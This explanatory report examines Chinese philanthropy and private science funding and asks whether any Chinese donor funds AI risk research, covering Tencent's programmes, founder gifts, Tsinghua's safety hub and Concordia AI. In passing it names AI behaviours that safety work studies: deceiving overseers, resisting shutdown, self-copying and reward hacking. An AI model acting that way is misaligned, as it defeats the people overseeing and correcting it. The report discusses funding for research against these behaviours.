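# Why Chinese philanthropy and private science funding do not support AI risk research

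## What is Chinese philanthropy, and what counts as AI risk research?

Chinese philanthropy is the money, goods and shares that companies and people in China give to charities, universities and other public causes. Companies supply about three quarters of what charities receive. Most donations go to health care and education, but science has become a favourite cause of the technology industry. Tencent, the company behind the messaging service WeChat, promised 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) over ten years for basic research, which aims at new knowledge rather than a product. The money goes through its New Cornerstone Science Foundation, as China Development Brief's *Tencent invests $1.4 billion in scientific research foundation* reported.

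AI risk research is work on preventing catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. In the West, a few private donors paid for much of the nonprofit work in this field, above all Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. China has leading AI companies and billionaires who fund science, but no publicly known counterpart to Moskovitz and Tuna.

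### AI risk, alignment and anquan

These catastrophes include the loss of human control over AI systems and misuse that could kill large numbers of people. A typical project might test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, or look for ways to detect a model deceiving the people who oversee it. Alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, is a large part of the field, though the boundary is not always clear. Every company that sells a chatbot trains it to follow instructions, which is a form of alignment. Such work counts as AI risk research when its purpose is to keep far more capable systems from doing catastrophic harm. Content moderation and data security are not part of the field.

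The Chinese word anquan (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so translators have to pick one, and the choice can be arbitrary. For example, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, a Chinese standard, has "security" in the English title its drafters gave it, but the translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University uses "safety" in most places, according to a translator's note.

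The word anquan can mean either "safety" or "security", which makes grants for AI safety hard to count. For example, the China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society, runs a small research fund called Kunpeng with the cybersecurity company NSFOCUS. The fund's 2024 call for proposals listed four fields: data anquan, AI anquan, cloud-computing anquan, and attack and defence (CCF, 2024). If "AI anquan" is translated as "AI safety", NSFOCUS counts as a Chinese corporate donor to AI safety. But the other three fields belong to cybersecurity, and according to the call, the fund should help bring outside research into NSFOCUS's products. The grants last one year and start at 80,000 yuan (about $11,000). A researcher could perhaps win one for work on loss of control, but a proposal on protecting a model from hackers seems a much better fit.

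Official usage extends "safety" further, to include censorship. Under the draft rules on training data in CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, safety includes people's physical safety, the prevention of disinformation, and the removal of criticism of Communist Party rule. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions for "red-teaming", or probing a model for bad answers, a process that covers the safety of ordinary users but gives priority to the political security of the regime. A company could fund a great deal of this work and honestly describe it as AI safety.

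Work labelled anquan can include AI risk research, so the label alone is not a reason to exclude it. The word appears in the Chinese name of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 and describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Carnegie Endowment (2025) treated the launch as evidence that Chinese debate has begun to deal more concretely with catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. Determining what a grant pays for requires reading its list of topics or, better, the resulting papers.

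### Who controls the money

Most organised private giving in China passes through foundations, which are registered charitable bodies that hold donated assets and make grants or run programmes. Caixin's *China’s Charities Contract for First Time as Donors Turn to Universities* (2026) reported 9,747 foundations at the end of June 2026. Only 1,283 of these are public fundraising foundations. The other 8,464 rely mainly on existing donors, such as a company, a family or a university's alumni.

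Formally, a foundation's council makes the decisions and its supervisors oversee the council. Annual reports give some idea of what else the authorities want to know. *2024年度工作报告* (2026), the annual report of the Renmin University of China Education Foundation in Beijing, begins with a pledge by council members and supervisors to bear legal responsibility for its accuracy. Its table of contents then lists council meetings, full-time staff, the foundation's Party organisation, earmarked funds, large donations and activities involving foreigners. Who actually controls the council depends on the type of foundation.

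In a company foundation, the company decides what to support. Tencent's main charity foundation took in 400 million yuan in 2024 and the insurer Ping An's took in 313 million, according to the Shenzhen Civil Affairs Bureau's official ranking, *2024年度深圳慈善捐赠榜*. A committee runs the programmes at New Cornerstone, but it was Tencent's chairman, Ma Huateng, who explained that the foundation would support basic science and not research close to application.

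Founders can also set up personal or family foundations, where they or their families choose the cause, but these remain scarce. *The past, present and future of Chinese philanthropy*, from the Swiss business school IMD, dates the first to 1986 and gives a later total of 268. One on the Shenzhen ranking, the Ye Chenghai Charity Foundation, is named after a pharmaceutical entrepreneur and received 84 million yuan in 2024. This would probably be the easiest type of foundation for a Chinese billionaire worried about AI to direct toward the problem, since no shareholders or university administrators need to agree.

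A donor can set up a charitable trust without creating a new organisation. The donor transfers assets to a trustee, which can be a trust company or a registered charity, and the trustee must spend them on the purpose the donor wrote into the deed. China had 2,062 such trusts by October 2024, fifteen times as many as five years earlier, according to Ministry of Civil Affairs figures in China Daily's *Over 15,000 charity organizations registered in China*.

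A university education foundation collects gifts for one university, which in practice runs it. The leading universities are public, so these gifts go to state institutions, though a large gift can come with an agreed purpose. Lei Jun, co-founder of the phone maker Xiaomi, gave Wuhan University 1.3 billion yuan in 2023, a record cash gift from an individual graduate to a mainland university, according to Caixin's *Major Public Universities Pocket Lion’s Share of Education Donations in China* (2024). Donations to university foundations rose from 14.96 billion yuan in 2022 to 20.69 billion in 2024, while Caixin found falling income at company and government-affiliated foundations.

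A few donors have used a foundation to run a university. An education foundation in Hangzhou runs Westlake University, which received many of the big personal gifts of 2018, according to Harvard Kennedy School's (2020) survey of elite donors. Two more such universities won approval in 2025, and China Association of Social Security's *2025 年中国慈善领域十大事件* ranked that among the year's ten main events in Chinese charity. One of them, in Ningbo, is the project of the chip entrepreneur Yu Renrong. Its funding shows how hard it often is to separate a founder's money from a company's. Caixin put Yu's own contributions at 2.65 billion yuan and the total with affiliated entities at 5.26 billion, so about half came from those entities.

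Some companies also fund academics through competitions that a learned society helps to run. The NSFOCUS fund works this way. So does a fund for research on artificial general intelligence from the payments company Ant Group, which awards 300,000 yuan per project, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 CAAI-Ant Group Research Fund (AGI Special Program)* (2026). Whether such grants appear in charity statistics depends on how the company and the society record them in their accounts.

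### How much China gives, and to what

*Giving China 2024*, a report by Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and the research firm Yishan Data, gives the fullest recent breakdown. It covers donations to Chinese social organisations and the Red Cross in 2023, which totalled 151 billion yuan ($20.6 billion). *Chinese charitable donations total 151b in 2023* (Liu, 2025) reports that companies gave 115.6 billion yuan, individuals 33.9 billion and other sources 1.5 billion. Health care received 55.5 billion, education 37.5 billion, social services 24.8 billion, scientific research 14.6 billion and emergency relief 6.1 billion.

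Estimates of total giving differ by a fair amount. Caixin's *China's Corporate Giving Falls as Philanthropy Shifts Beyond Cash* (2026) cites a Social Sciences Academic Press report that put the 2024 total at 126 billion yuan, down 8.7 per cent from the year before. That implies about 138 billion for 2023, which is some 13 billion below the Tsinghua figure, a gap nearly as large as the whole research category. The 2023 total was also unusual because it included a single overseas gift in kind, worth 23.6 billion yuan, to the China Primary Health Care Foundation. If *Giving China* counted all of it as a company donation, excluding it would lower the companies' share from 77 per cent to 72, which is still a large majority.

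These figures do not show how much is spent on AI risk. The 14.6 billion yuan for scientific research is one undivided sum, and EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) points out that it does not identify money for AI safety. It might not include a gift to a university for a centre on AI risk, since statisticians could equally file that gift under education. Ten million yuan would fund a small research group for some time, but it is less than 0.1 per cent of the research category, too little to notice in a yearly total. A finer classification would not necessarily help, because a line for "AI anquan" would combine loss of control with hacking and censorship. Evidence of spending on AI risk therefore has to come from individual donors and their programmes.

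### Companies in China, individuals in America

The split between corporate and individual donations is more informative, especially when compared with the American split. Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026) has the latest US estimates.

| Source of gifts | China, 2023 (Liu) | United States, 2025 (Giving USA) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 76.6% | 7.1% |
| Individuals | 22.4% | 63.9% |
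| Foundations | no separate figure | 19.0% |
| Bequests | no separate figure | 10.1% |
| Other | 1.0% | no such category |

The columns do not match exactly. The American estimates count foundations and bequests separately from individual giving. Since bequests and much foundation money came from personal fortunes, the table if anything understates the contrast. The 2025 share for American individuals was also the second-lowest on record, Fortune (2026) reported.

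Chinese individuals give far less through formal channels than Americans do. Chinese companies gave about $16 billion in 2023 and American companies about $44 billion in 2025, while the corresponding figures for individuals are roughly $4.6 billion and $394 billion.

A survey by Peking University (2025) estimated that individuals in China give about 150 billion yuan a year when informal gifts are counted, compared with 30 to 40 billion through charities. But the typical donor in the survey gave between 100 and 499 yuan over the year, and small or informal gifts do not build research institutes, so the very rich matter more. Harvard Kennedy School (2025), which tracks Chinese donations above 1 million yuan, found that individuals headed its list of elite donors in 2021 for the first time since the series began in 2017. Some personal fortunes in Chinese philanthropy are therefore large enough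 to found a field of research, even though companies account for most of the total.

Who gives matters because a company has to justify its gifts to shareholders, staff and officials, which favours causes that nobody will object to. The carmaker BYD, for example, launched a 3 billion yuan education fund in 2024, one of the larger corporate gifts reported in The Diplomat's *2024 Was a Dismal Year for Chinese Philanthropy* (2025). Chinese law also favours such causes. Bridgespan's guide to corporate giving, *高影响力企业捐赠策略* (2025), describes how the state made social responsibility a legal duty of companies in 2005 and has continued to steer their giving through legislation. A company that sells AI would also find it awkward to sponsor research into how AI might cause a catastrophe. An individual, by contrast, can back an obscure or unwelcome idea on personal conviction alone, which is more or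 less how Moskovitz and Tuna came to fund AI risk research.

That argument is plausible, but individual Chinese donors have not been especially adventurous either. In 2018 poverty relief overtook education as the leading cause among elite donors, which Harvard Kennedy School attributed largely to Xi Jinping's call the previous autumn for an all-out fight against poverty. The top individual donor that year, Lu Weiding of the car-parts group Wanxiang, put 600 million yuan into a fund for rural development. Environmental causes drew less than 1 per cent of elite giving. If rich individuals follow national priorities almost as closely as companies do, a shift from corporate to personal giving would not by itself bring money to AI risk research.

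### The claim

The claim to test is that no Chinese donor funds AI risk research at scale. A donor here is a company, foundation, trust or person in China that gives money away. State grants and AI companies' in-house research do not count.

"At scale" means that one donor has committed at least 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million), in a single gift or across a programme, with preventing catastrophic harm from AI as a stated purpose. A single Chinese programme of that size would disprove the claim. According to Caixin, the consultancy Ming Shan Dao uses the same sum to define large gifts to Chinese universities. The threshold is well above a routine academic grant. Ant Group would have to make 34 of its 300,000-yuan awards to reach it, and NSFOCUS 125 of its smallest. But it is low by Western standards. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood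 Research, an American nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, about 24 times the threshold.

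## What do China's science foundations and prizes pay for?

New Cornerstone, the Xplorer Prize and the Future Science Prize are among the best-known private sources of science money in China. Their money goes mainly to established researchers in mathematics, the natural sciences, engineering and medicine. Some goes to AI as a branch of computing or as a tool for other sciences, but none of the three has a category for AI risk research. None of them bans it, though, and a single New Cornerstone grant is larger than the 10 million yuan threshold, so it matters who is eligible and who chooses the winners.

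### New Cornerstone

Tencent announced the New Cornerstone Investigator Program in 2022, along with its 10 billion yuan pledge. Tencent supplies the money, scientists lead the programme, and the China Association for Science and Technology, the official federation of the country's scientific societies, supervises it, according to Zhang (2022), in *Tencent to invest 10 billion yuan to support scientific research*. Wang Wurong, a Tencent vice-president and the programme's secretary-general, explained its purpose by noting that private sources can pay for a substantial part of basic science in developed countries, whereas in China the vast majority of the money comes from the central government. Tencent was trying to broaden the funding of basic science in general, not to solve a particular scientific problem.

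The programme covers two fields: mathematics and physical sciences, and biological and biomedical sciences. It also encourages interdisciplinary work. Computer science is only a small part of it. In the first field, NYU Shanghai's *2025 New Cornerstone Investigator Program* (2025) lists mathematics, physics, chemistry, and theoretical computer science with no immediate prospect of industrial use. Theoretical computer science studies what computers can and cannot do in principle, mostly by proving theorems. Most AI research involves training models and measuring how they behave, so it does not obviously fit the programme.

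The New Cornerstone Investigator Program gives experimental scientists up to 5 million yuan a year and theorists up to 3 million. Over the five-year term, that is up to 25 million yuan (about $3.7 million) or 15 million (about $2.2 million) per person, and holders can apply for a second term. Zhejiang University's *Three ZJU scientists selected into New Cornerstone Investigator Program* (2023) gives examples of the research it funds. Sun Binyong works on the Langlands program, a web of conjectures in number theory. Tong Limin tries to confine a beam of light to the size of an atom, and Hu Hailan studies how the brain regulates emotions and social behaviour.

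The foundation's motto is to fund people, not projects. It does not assign investigators research tasks, count their papers or set a deadline for results, whereas government grants in China usually come with a clear goal or a deadline. When the programme began, it asked only for an optional two-page report at the end of the year, according to Zhang in *Tencent launches US$1.5 billion fund to give Chinese scientists freedom*.

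This freedom means that an investigator who became worried about AI could start working on its risks immediately, without asking permission, which is rare with grants of this size. But Tencent cannot use the programme to commission such work, because the foundation does not tell investigators what to study. This rule also makes it hard to count a New Cornerstone grant as AI risk funding. If a professor who works on alignment won 25 million yuan, the sum would be well above the threshold, but the grant's only stated purpose would be to support that professor.

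New Cornerstone has chosen three cohorts so far. Tencent hoped to find 60 scientists in the first round, and the programme named 58 in January 2023. It added 46 that October, as Science and Technology Daily's *46 Scientists from China Get Social Funding for Basic Research* (2023) reported. The third cohort, from the 2025 round, has 35 members with an average age of 45, according to BCCCI's *Science program names 35 new fellows*. Nine qualified as young scientists, although the call reserved only six places for that group. The cohort also includes the programme's first foreign researcher, Yuval Rinkevich, who studies how organs repair themselves after injury.

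The first three rounds selected 139 investigators. The fourth opened on 1 November 2026 and closes on 15 January 2027, with at most 35 places and results due in the second half of 2027, according to *首次跨年！2027年度“新基石研究员项目”启动申报* (赵, 2026). Cohorts have become smaller, but the foundation is not short of money. The first five years of funding for all 139 investigators would cost about 2.1 billion yuan if they were all theorists and about 3.5 billion if they were all experimentalists. Either way, most of Tencent's 10 billion yuan pledge is left for renewals, later cohorts and the foundation's other programme, the Xplorer Prize. Tencent could pay for a sizeable AI risk programme out of that pledge if the company and the scientists who run the foundation wanted one.

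### The Xplorer Prize

Ma Huateng launched the Xplorer Prize in 2018 with 14 scientists, including the Nobel laureate Yang Chen-Ning, the quantum physicist Pan Jianwei and the computer scientist Gao Wen. The Tencent Foundation put up an initial 1 billion yuan, according to CGTN's *Tencent, Chinese scientists initiate award program to prompt sci-tech development* (2018). New Cornerstone now runs the prize. Each year up to 50 scientists win 3 million yuan (about $446,000) each, paid in five equal yearly instalments, which they can spend as they like. By August 2026, 397 people had won the prize, according to 操's *2026年“科学探索奖”获奖名单揭晓 首位“95后”获奖人产生* (2026).

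The Xplorer Prize works more like a grant than a prize. Applicants submit a five-year research plan, and Xplorer Prize (2025), the organisers' FAQ for applicants, states that the plan counts for more than past achievements. Applications go through three rounds of review, the last of which includes an interview. Reviewers do not try to balance regions or institutions.

The prize covers far more of science than New Cornerstone does. NYU Shanghai's *2025 XPLORER PRIZE* (2025) lists ten fields:

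- mathematics and physics
- chemistry and new materials
- astronomy and earth sciences
- life sciences
- medical science
- information and electronics
- energy and environmental protection
- advanced manufacturing
- transport and construction
- interdisciplinary research at the frontiers of science

Nine of these fields date from the launch, and the organisers added medical science later. AI has no field of its own. It fits most naturally under information and electronics, where Wang Guangyu won in 2022 for bringing AI into medical treatment, China Daily reported. It could also fit under the interdisciplinary field, where Zhou Tiankuang of the Beijing Institute of Technology won in 2026 for research on intelligent optoelectronic computing, which uses light as well as electronics to process information (Yicai, *China's Xplorer Prize Names First Post-1995 Laureate as Female Winners Hit Record*,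 2026). Both awards went to work that makes AI or computing more useful. They show that reviewers accept AI as a subject, but not how the same reviewers would judge a plan about the dangers of AI.

Winners' employers are less varied than their subjects. The organisers say they encourage researchers at companies to apply, but all 50 winners in 2026 came from 30 universities, hospitals and research institutes in 13 cities. Some of these institutions are less famous, such as Shandong Agricultural University and Southwest Petroleum University, which had their first winners that year. Researchers outside such institutions, including safety staff at AI companies, appear to have a poor chance of winning.

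Most winners are also well into their careers. Their average age in 2026 was 40.5, and 27 of the 50 were between 41 and 45, according to 智东西's *2026年科学探索奖揭榜！50位青年科学家获奖，王虹合作者在列* (2026). To attract younger scientists, the organisers began in 2025 to reserve one place in each field for men of 35 or under and women of 38 or under. These age groups' share of applicants rose from 11 per cent in 2024 to 21 per cent in 2025 and 22 per cent in 2026. At most ten reserved places nearly doubled the share, which suggests that Chinese scientists respond quickly when a funder signals what it wants. A reserved place for AI safety might have a similar effect, although far fewer people could apply for it.

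Some evidence suggests that the money also changes what winners work on. Zhou Huanping, a professor at Peking University, told China Daily that the prize gave her the confidence to move from short, easy projects to less certain and more important ones. This is weak evidence because it is one winner's account in a favourable news story, but it fits what one would expect from money without conditions. The same would apply to a winner who wanted to take up an unfashionable subject such as loss of control.

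### The Future Science Prize

A group of Chinese scientists and entrepreneurs established the Future Science Prize in 2016. It has three awards, each worth $1 million (about 7 million yuan), for life sciences, physical sciences, and mathematics and computer science. By 2026 it had gone to 49 people.

Unlike the two Tencent programmes, the Future Science Prize rewards finished work. Under the rules in Future Science Prize (2026), the work must have had a profound international impact, and it must be original and of lasting significance or have stood the test of time. The researcher must also have done most of it in mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan. A committee of scientists chooses the winners with the help of international peer review. A discovery about how to control AI systems could meet these conditions one day, but somebody else would have to pay for the research first. Such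 a prize can make an existing field more attractive, but it does much less to start a new one.

AI research fits best under the award for mathematics and computer science. In 2026 that award went to Yuan Xinyi of Peking University for work in arithmetic geometry, which uses geometry to study equations in whole numbers. *China's Future Science Prize Honors Scientists for Advances in Cell Biology* (Jin, 2026) reported that the other two awards that year honoured research on how cells recycle their own material and on solids with very small pores. A newer international prize, based in Shanghai and given by the World Laureates Foundation, also combines mathematics and computer science. Its 2026 award in those subjects went to Ingrid Daubechies of Duke University, whose work on wavelets underlies much of image compression (Xinhua, *China unveils winners of prize for global scientists*, 2026).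 One year's winners cannot show a bias against AI, but they show that an award with "computer science" in its name need not bring much money to AI.

| Programme | Set up by | Award per person | Fields | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Cornerstone Investigator Program | Tencent | Up to 25 million yuan over five years for experimental work, 15 million for theoretical | Mathematics and physical sciences; biological and biomedical sciences | International peer review at the first stage; a committee of senior scientists leads |
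| Xplorer Prize | Ma Huateng and 14 scientists, with Tencent's money | 3 million yuan over five years | Ten, with AI mostly under information and electronics | Three rounds of review by Chinese and foreign experts, ending with an interview |
| Future Science Prize | A group of scientists and entrepreneurs | $1 million | Life sciences; physical sciences; mathematics and computer science | International peer review and a committee of scientists |

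### Who picks the winners

All three programmes fix their fields in advance, and senior scientists then choose people within them. Some of these scientists hold roles in several organisations. Shi Yigong, the president of Westlake University, chairs New Cornerstone's scientific committee and co-founded the Xplorer Prize. Deng Li, a vice-president of Westlake, sits on the committee that manages Xplorer. Pan Jianwei and Gao Wen, both founders of the prize, chair that committee, according to *首位“95后”入选，第八届“科学探索奖”名单揭晓* (赵, 2026).

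The winners overlap too. An Xplorer winner may later apply to New Cornerstone, but a New Cornerstone investigator may not apply for the prize, so anyone who wins both wins the prize first. Together the two programmes have made 536 awards. In September, 21st Century Business Herald's *腾讯首席人才官奚丹：腾讯支持基础科研的决心不会改变* (2026) reported that the foundation put the number of scientists it had supported at nearly 500. If that figure is right, at least three dozen people have won both.

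Leaving the choice to scientists gives Tencent less opportunity to steer the grants toward its own products and makes the awards credible among researchers. Reviewers recused themselves over conflicts of interest 449 times during the 2026 Xplorer round, and a five-member committee oversees the whole process and handles complaints.

The drawback is that the system depends on what leading scientists already recognise as good work. Deng described original research as work that attracts the attention of the top specialists closest to the subject. An established field has plenty of such specialists, who can also nominate candidates and write references. AI risk research is a young field, so its candidates have fewer senior people to call on and can lose out even if no one is hostile to the subject.

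But the stated criteria leave room for unusual subjects. Shi said in 2022 that he wanted candidates to "go in a research direction that no one else has tried", and the fourth New Cornerstone call counts posing an entirely new scientific question as a sign of merit. The organisers have also brought in more reviewers from abroad, who made up over 40 per cent of Xplorer's reviewers in 2026 and do all of New Cornerstone's first-stage reviewing. That should help candidates whose closest peers work in California or London. The choice of fields therefore looks like a bigger obstacle for AI risk research than the reviewers' standards, at least at New Cornerstone.

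### Gifts from founders

Technology founders who give their own money do not need to go through any of this, and their gifts can be very large. Lei Jun's gift to Wuhan University would pay for 52 New Cornerstone grants at the experimental rate. Yu Renrong's personal contributions to the Eastern Institute of Technology, his new university in Ningbo, come to more than a quarter of Tencent's ten-year pledge. A founder giving on this scale could easily endow a centre for AI risk research with 10 million yuan, which is less than 1 per cent of Lei's gift.

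But these founders have given their money to universities, whose leaders make their own decisions about whom to hire. A gift to an existing university, such as Wuhan, adds to departments that are already there. A donor who builds a new one has more say at the start and could in principle make AI risk one of its specialities. But the donor must recruit well-known scientists to build the university's reputation, and they bring their own views about which subjects deserve a laboratory. At Westlake, the president and a vice-president also help to run Tencent's programmes, so the same people can direct private money that reaches science by different routes.

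A donor could still fund AI risk research through a university, since most universities would presumably accept money for a centre on almost any respectable subject. But the donor would have to ask for it, because a general gift for science is unlikely to go to AI risk research. Whether any donor has asked, and how tax rules and political pressure affect such gifts, are separate questions.

### How an alignment researcher would fare

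Suppose a 36-year-old researcher called Lin has a doctorate in machine learning and runs a small group at a university in Shanghai. She has supervised doctoral students for three years. She wants to learn how to tell when an AI model is deceiving the people who oversee it, and she needs five years of funding.

She looks at New Cornerstone first because its grants are larger. She can apply without her university's approval, and she meets several of the conditions: she is under 55, works full-time in mainland China, has led basic research projects, spends at least nine months a year on research and is not one of the university's leaders. But applicants must also have been qualified to supervise doctoral students, or have held an equivalent position, for at least five years, so she has to wait two more years. If she worked for an independent group, this rule would probably exclude her permanently,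 since such groups do not normally train doctoral students, although her position there might count as equivalent.

If she waits and the foundation opens another round on the same terms, her next problem is the choice of field. She plans to train models to deceive and then test ways of catching them. That is experimental computer science, and New Cornerstone's definition covers only theoretical computer science. A company could also use a good lie detector for AI immediately, so her work might count as too close to industry.

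She could turn her question into a theoretical one, for example by trying to prove when an overseer with little computing power can check the answers of a much more powerful system. Theoretical computer scientists have studied similar questions for decades under the name of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a strong prover. Such theoretical work would fit the definition and could bring her up to 3 million yuan a year. Once she had the grant, nobody would stop her from going back to her experiments.

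Lin would still have to show what she has achieved. The fourth-round rules let an applicant present up to three scientific contributions from the past ten years, and all the supporting papers must date from after the applicant qualified as a doctoral supervisor. Lin therefore couldn't submit anything she published as a student or junior researcher. 赵 reports that the foundation wants to focus on people's work since they became independent. This is reasonable in mathematics or biology, where many candidates have led groups for a decade or more, but in a field as new as alignment, much of a good researcher's work may predate their qualification as a supervisor.

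If she got past that, she would have a small chance. International specialists would read her application at the first stage, and she could find some who know the subject well. She would then compete with mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists for no more than 35 places. The 2025 round set aside six of these for young scientists (women under 43 and men under 40), so at 38 she might still qualify for one.

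The Xplorer Prize suits her better, and she can apply now. The 2026 rules (科学探索奖, 2026) require applicants to have a doctorate and a full-time job in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau, and no formal employment abroad. Women must be 48 or under and men 45 or under. She does not need to have supervised anyone. She needs three referees with the rank of full professor or its equivalent, unless one of the prize's invited nominators nominates her. The referees do not have to be experts on alignment, so senior colleagues in machine learning would do.

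She then has to pick a field. Information and electronics is the safe choice. The interdisciplinary field would require her to show that she uses one discipline's methods to solve problems in another, which she might manage if she borrowed from psychology or neuroscience. Her plan can be up to 3,000 Chinese characters long, and it has to convince the reviewers that her question is original.

The rules on content would probably not be a problem for her, but they could be for a colleague who tests whether AI models help people make biological weapons. 新基石科学基金会's *“科学探索奖”申报指南（2026 年）* (2026), the official guideline for applicants, forbids classified or "sensitive" information but does not define "sensitive". It also requires projects that touch on the security of technology, such as biosecurity or information security, to strictly follow national laws and ethical rules. These projects are still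 eligible, but a careful applicant might leave out the details that would make the danger clear to a reviewer.

Lin meets every formal condition for Xplorer, so if she fails, it will be because other applicants beat her. The fifty awards are spread over ten fields, about five per field. In information and electronics, she is likely to compete with people who design chips or communication networks and can point to results that any engineer would recognise. Her age helps, because she is eligible for the place that each field offers to younger scientists. Pan Jianwei has also said that reviewers lean toward the younger of two equally good applicants. If she applied three years in a row without success, she would have to wait at least a year before applying again.

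If she won, she would get 600,000 yuan a year, enough for a few students and some computing but not for a large team. She might do better by proposing more conventional work, such as making AI models more reliable, and then using the money for the work she cares about, which the prize would allow. But this route depends on a scientist who already cares about AI risk, and neither programme gives other scientists much reason to study it.

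She also could not easily use either programme to found an organisation, because the awards go to individual scientists. Four Xplorer winners could perhaps pool their money to get 12 million yuan, slightly more than the threshold. But each would first have to win separately, and all four would need to keep their full-time jobs elsewhere until the new organisation could employ them.

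## Has any Chinese donor paid for AI risk research?

No Chinese donor is known to have committed 10 million yuan to AI risk research. The closest possible cases involve a new AI safety hub at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, but the sources of their funding are unclear. Some companies fund university research that sounds similar but is mostly about cybersecurity. Accounts from people in or close to the field suggest that independent researchers have very little money. The evidence is incomplete, so a donor that it doesn't cover could exist.

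### Award winners

Private money could already have reached AI risk research through a prize winner who works on it. New Cornerstone, the Xplorer Prize and the Future Science Prize have together made 585 awards. None of the winners named in news coverage, such as Wang Guangyu (2022), Sun Binyong (2023) and Zhou Tiankuang (2026), is known for work on AI risk. But journalists and universities name only a few winners, and the conclusion that private Chinese funding is absent is not based on a check of all 585 awards. Some of the computer scientists who were not named may well have written about alignment.

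A recipient who works on AI risk would be weak evidence that a donor had paid for that research, since New Cornerstone grants have no stated subject and the Future Science Prize rewards finished work. Xplorer applicants, however, submit a research plan, so a winning plan on loss of control would clearly show that Tencent's money had gone to AI risk research. Four such winners would be needed to pass the threshold, and even they would be weak evidence that Tencent had set out to fund the field.

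### Company money at universities

In November 2026 Alibaba and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, in Wuhan, agreed to set up a joint research centre. TMTPost's *华中科技大学与阿里巴巴联合成立AI前沿安全研究中心* calls it a centre for "frontier anquan", which a translator could easily turn into "frontier AI safety". The centre is starting with nine projects in four areas:

- attacks on large models and defences against them
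- the security of AI agents and of the devices they run on
- the security of intelligent systems and software
- data sharing and privacy

This is mostly cybersecurity. The work on agents comes closest to AI risk, because an agent that acts on a computer without permission concerns both security engineers and people worried about loss of control. But according to TMTPost, the centre is meant to solve problems that ordinary people have when they use AI. It is also a partnership rather than a gift, and Alibaba has a commercial interest in the results because it sells AI models and cloud computing.

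The grants that companies make through learned societies are also hard to classify. Whether one is philanthropy or contracted research depends on who picks the topics and who can use the results. The NSFOCUS fund looks like contracted research, because the company wants to put the findings into its products. Ant Group's awards for research on artificial general intelligence are less clear, because a project on controlling such a system might qualify and Ant might have no immediate use for the results. Tencent, Alibaba and Ant also have funds with the China Computer Federation, and one of their calls for proposals could include catastrophic risk.

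Companies also donate to AI institutes. In December 2025 the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China (UESTC), in Chengdu, held a signing ceremony for donations to the development fund of AI-HSS, an institute then one year old. According to UESTC's AI-HSS, in *Donation Signing Ceremony for Development Fund of AI-HSS Held* (2025), the guests included executives from a biotechnology group, a robot maker and another technology company, and a senior figure from the university's education foundation. The gifts have no evident connection with AI risk, but they show that a new AI institute can attract company donors smaller than Tencent. A university institute for AI risk research could presumably raise money in the same way.

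A founder's own foundation might be a more likely source of money for AI risk research than these company schemes. He Xiangjian, the founder of the appliance maker Midea, has a foundation that funds AI research, but it is unclear whether any of that funding has gone to work on catastrophic risk.

### The hub at Tsinghua

Tsinghua's College of AI launched an AI safety hub (清智人工智能安全枢纽) in July 2026. The university listed the launch in its news on 21 July, along with an international symposium on AI safety. The fullest account in English is *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, whose host, Nathan Labenz, flew to Beijing for the launch.

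Judging by the launch, the word anquan in the name almost certainly refers to AI safety. The research presented there drew on work by Redwood Research, by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, and by Palisade Research, which studies whether models resist shutdown or copy themselves. Speakers said they wanted the hub to resemble Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, which give AI safety researchers a place to work together. They counted about sixteen such hubs worldwide and hoped to join the leading ones. They plan to send students abroad and bring in residents from other countries, and the founding board includes a European professor who is moving to Beijing.

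The hub does AI risk research, or at least intends to. The show notes for The Cognitive Revolution describe the speakers, the board and the research, but do not name a funder. Tsinghua may be covering the costs from its own budget, which would make this mostly public money. If the hub uses rooms in an existing building and its staff are already on the university's payroll, it may not have needed a donor at all. The money could also come from a government grant or from abroad. According to EconoTimes, a foreign nonprofit would need either a registered office in China or a Chinese partner whose bank account the funds pass through.

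A Chinese company or graduate may have given money to the hub. The *Social Donation* web page of Tsinghua University's College of AI invites donations from organisations, companies and individuals. The hub could easily cost more than 10 million yuan over several years, since residents need stipends and housing and students need plane tickets. If one Chinese donor has promised to pay for it, the claim that no Chinese donor funds AI risk research at scale is false.

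### How independent groups pay their way

Concordia AI is probably the best-known independent group in China that works on AI risk. Kwan Yee Ng, who works there, described it as a "Beijing based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance" in a talk, *AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024). A social enterprise is a business with a public purpose that usually earns at least part of its income from sales. The term suggests that Concordia has customers, but it may also have donors, since many social enterprises accept grants.

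Concordia gives away a lot of its work. It publishes a yearly report, *State of AI Safety in China*, and runs a public database of Chinese papers on the subject. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform scores 47 leading models on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control. In July 2026 it also held a forum in Shanghai whose speakers included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning. The money for this work could come from Concordia's customers, a foreign foundation or a Chinese donor, so a list of its main sources of income would directly test the claim.

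Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, listed "AI safety funding" among the topics of its thirtieth brief, on 15 October 2026. From the title alone, the item could be about a new donor, a government programme or a shortage of both.

A younger group has been more open about needing money. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) wrote that they had created one of the largest AI safety communities in China, and that people there badly lack access to talent and resources. They ended by inviting research partnerships, investments and donations. They posted this in English on LessWrong, a mostly American forum where people have discussed AI risk for many years, and especially invited replies from experienced researchers in the West. A group with a generous Chinese donor would have less reason to ask there, though the post doesn't prove that they had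 none.

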